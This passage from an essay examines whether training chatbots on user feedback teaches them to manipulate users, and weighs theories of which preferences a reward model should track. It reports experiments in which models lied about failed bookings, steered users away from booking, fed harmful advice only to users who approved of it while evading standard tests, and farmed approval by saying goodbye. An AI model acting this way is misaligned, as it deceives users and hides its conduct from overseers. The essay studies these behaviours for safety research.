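RLHF resembles several of these rules, depending on how developers use it. Annotators judge an answer after reading it, which is close to the final-reward rule, so an answer can get a high rating because it flatters or persuades the annotator. A developer who fits a reward model once and then uses it to train a chatbot for long conversations is closer to the initial-reward rule. Both comparisons are loose because annotators are usually not the people who will use the chatbot.

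The last rule gives the strongest protection, since it leaves no version of the person worse off by that version's own standards. But it would forbid nudging Diana or serving Marta the bitter drink at the café. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no rule is right in every situation, but they are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

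### Do systems trained on user feedback learn to influence users?

Bob's case is invented, so it can't show whether training produces such behaviour in practice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After a few rounds of training, the model told users that a failed booking had succeeded, or talked them out of booking. It also encouraged drug use and violence among users who wanted encouragement.

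One of their tests resembles Bob's case. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users tried the harmful thing. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but they also found that when only 2% of simulated users approved of harmful advice, the chatbot learned to recognise those users, gave them harmful advice and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

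Safeguards only partly worked. The researchers used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to steer users away from booking.

These experiments show that models can learn manipulative strategies in training when those strategies earn approval. AI models produced the ratings, so the experiments don't show how often real users would reward manipulation. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which also trains models on feedback from simulated audiences, points out that real people can check claims elsewhere and penalise invented ones.

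Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report a test with real users of Meta's chatbot. Users can mark a reply with a heart, which they do for about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the hearts and gave it different weights in the chatbot's training:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
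|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply after reply, and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Saying goodbye was a way to get more hearts, but Han and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot changed what users wanted.

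Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI model to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for those that might lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not their own or act against their values. Severe cases of the most common risk, false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, the flagged ones received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but below average where they appeared to have acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that many regretted, such as sending a message it had written. The first result fits the example of Bob, who approves once his beliefs have changed. But these users may already have leaned towards those beliefs, and nobody knows how they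 would have rated a more careful answer.

A reward model does not necessarily learn this kind of approval. Sharma and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The share of disempowering answers among its picks changed little as it was given more answers to choose from.

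None of these studies tested the whole sequence in Bob's example, in which training on feedback leads a system to change real people's preferences and so earn more approval. The month-long UK trial found that a warm chatbot increased people's interest in AI companionship, but the researchers had set the warmth themselves.

### Should a reward model track stable preferences?

One response to all this is that a reward model should ignore passing reactions and track stable preferences. The argument has three premises:

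1. People have stable preferences.
2. Developers can measure them.
3. Stable preferences have more authority than momentary ones.

Lambert and colleagues list the existence of preferences as the first assumption behind RLHF, and mention behavioural economists who doubt that preferences exist. On this view, "preference" is a convenient label for a mixture of psychological tendencies, social norms, duties and legal limits. But some likings do persist, as many did in the six-day trial of drinks.

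The first premise also depends on what counts as a change. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016), a survey of economic theories, gives the example of someone who buys ice cream in July and winter boots in January. We could say that their preferences changed, or that they have always preferred ice cream in hot weather and boots in cold. Jacobs concludes that stability is strictly a matter of definition, because an economist can always add whatever changed to the description of the preference. This makes the premise easy to defend, but a reward model would then need to know the relevant circumstances, which for a chatbot might be the user's task, mood and history.

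The second premise is harder to defend. Researchers observe only choices, and Jacobs explains that they can test whether preferences are stable only by assuming that people choose rationally, and can test whether people choose rationally only by assuming that preferences are stable. If Marta orders lemonade on Tuesday after a week of the bitter drink, her taste may have changed, she may have chosen carelessly, or she may have left the last bottle for someone else. The economist Amartya Sen described a similar case, a person who would never take the biggest slice of cake but is happy to be made to take it. Interpreting choices is harder still when people form their preferences on the spot.

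Asking a person the same question repeatedly can show which answers they keep giving, but not whether they are glad to have the preferences behind them. Lambert and colleagues note that people also have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a smoker may wish not to want cigarettes. A choice between two chatbot answers does not record this second kind of preference.

There is a good argument for the third premise. A reward model may shape a chatbot for months, so it should not depend on a reaction that lasts only a few hours. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish shallow preferences from values, the deeper principles that guide a person across many situations. Some users who had sent a message written by Claude later said "it wasn't me".

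But present pleasure matters too. A glass of water is worth having even though thirst passes within minutes. Jacobs cites Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, who distinguish the utility people experience from the utility that guides their decisions. A joke that a user enjoys once and never wants to hear again has done the user some good, but a search for lasting preferences would miss that benefit.

A preference can also be stable because of habit or manipulation. Bob the conspiracy theorist asks for conspiracy content every time, as long as the system keeps showing it to him. His retest agreement would be 100%, so a developer who kept only the most repeatable labels would keep his.

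Some changes in preference are growth. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If a developer trains the chatbot on his preferences from that time, which might have been stable for years, the chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

The third premise therefore fails as a general rule. Getting the same answer repeatedly is good evidence that a preference is more than noise, but the cases of Bob and Charlie show that a preference can last even though no one should act on it. Economists and philosophers have proposed other ways to decide which preferences should count.

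### Tastes that stay fixed

In 1977, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that tastes don't change. People use goods, time and skill to produce the things they ultimately want, and their skill grows with practice. Someone who listens to a lot of classical music gets better at appreciating it, so they enjoy each hour more even though their underlying taste is the same. Likewise, Marta always wanted interesting flavours and has learned to find them in the bitter drink. The café should trust her later verdict because she has become more skilled at tasting it.

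Jacobs points out that nobody can observe this skill directly. An economist could therefore say that Bob, too, has merely become more skilled at appreciating conspiracy theories, and could explain any other change in preferences the same way.

The best reply is that the rival theory is no stricter. Becker and Robert Michael argued that economists who allow tastes to change can explain any behaviour by saying that tastes changed. The fixed-taste theory at least requires them to say what else changed, and researchers can sometimes check that claim. If Marta has learned to notice flavours, for example, she should also have become better at telling other bitter drinks apart. Under this theory, developers of a reward model should look for a missing input, such as the user's experience, before concluding that the user's tastes have changed.

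### What people would want if they knew more

Other philosophers would count informed preferences, the ones a person would have after learning the facts and reflecting calmly. Richard Brandt described the ideal judge as fully informed, vividly imaginative and impartial. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The informed-preference view explains the shopping experiment well, since buyers withdrew their approval once they learned that a chatbot had misled them.

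Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can reach such a state, so nobody can give feedback from it. Facts may not settle matters of taste either. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't know what some experiences are like until they have had them, and that the experience may change what they care about. On her first day, Marta can read everything about the drink and still not know what it is like to enjoy it.

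Defenders can reply that a modest version is enough. A developer can discover that some approval disappears when people learn one relevant fact, even if no user is perfectly informed. Telling Bob which claims are false is a fair test of his enthusiasm, though he might not believe the correction. The method is better at ruling out badly founded preferences than at choosing between well-founded ones.

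### Giving each self a weight

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats the problem as one of combining the views of a person's past, present and future selves. Each self values the available options, and the person chooses by a weighted average of those values. We can apply the idea to ten steps of Bob's example. If natural Bob has weight w and the conspiracy theorist has the rest, the totals are

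leave him alone: 100w − 1,000 × (1 − w)

show the content: −1,000w + 1,000 × (1 − w)

The two are equal when w, the weight on natural Bob, is about 0.65. The system should leave him alone if w is higher than that and show him the content if it is lower, so equal weights would favour turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

This method needs a common unit for comparing the two selves' preferences, which choices alone don't provide. It is also open to manipulation, because a system that can create a new self may create one whose preferences support the system's own plans.

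Pettigrew's approach does not require equal weights, so a person could give little or no weight to a self produced by deception. A defender can add that people already make such trade-offs when they choose a career or decide to have children, knowing that either may change what they value. Maximising only the initial reward also sets weights implicitly, with 1 on the first self and 0 on all the others. But someone still has to judge which changes came from deception before setting the weights.

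### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than treat preferences as its target. They argue that the people the system affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. Pharmacists already follow the standards of their role, instead of selling whatever a customer wants most or trying to decide which of the customer's future selves should count.

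A reasonable standard for the café might be to serve what Marta orders, suggest other drinks openly and tell her about any commission. The café could follow this standard without deciding which of her preferences are the real ones. Bob's system would fail a similar standard if it presented false claims as true, however much he came to enjoy them.

One objection is that standards change as well, and that powerful companies may write them to suit themselves. Standards also leave many choices open. A rule against deception doesn't determine whether a chatbot should be warm or brisk, or how long its answers should be.

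The best reply is that standards can set limits, and a chatbot can follow the user's tastes, including passing ones, within those limits. Standards can be public, so people can contest them in a way that they can't contest scores inside a reward model. A developer would then need a reward model mainly for matters such as tone and length, where a wrong guess about which self to please does less harm. Even there, small preferences can add up, as the trials of warm chatbots suggest, so the standards would also have to cover how far a chatbot may shape users' tastes.
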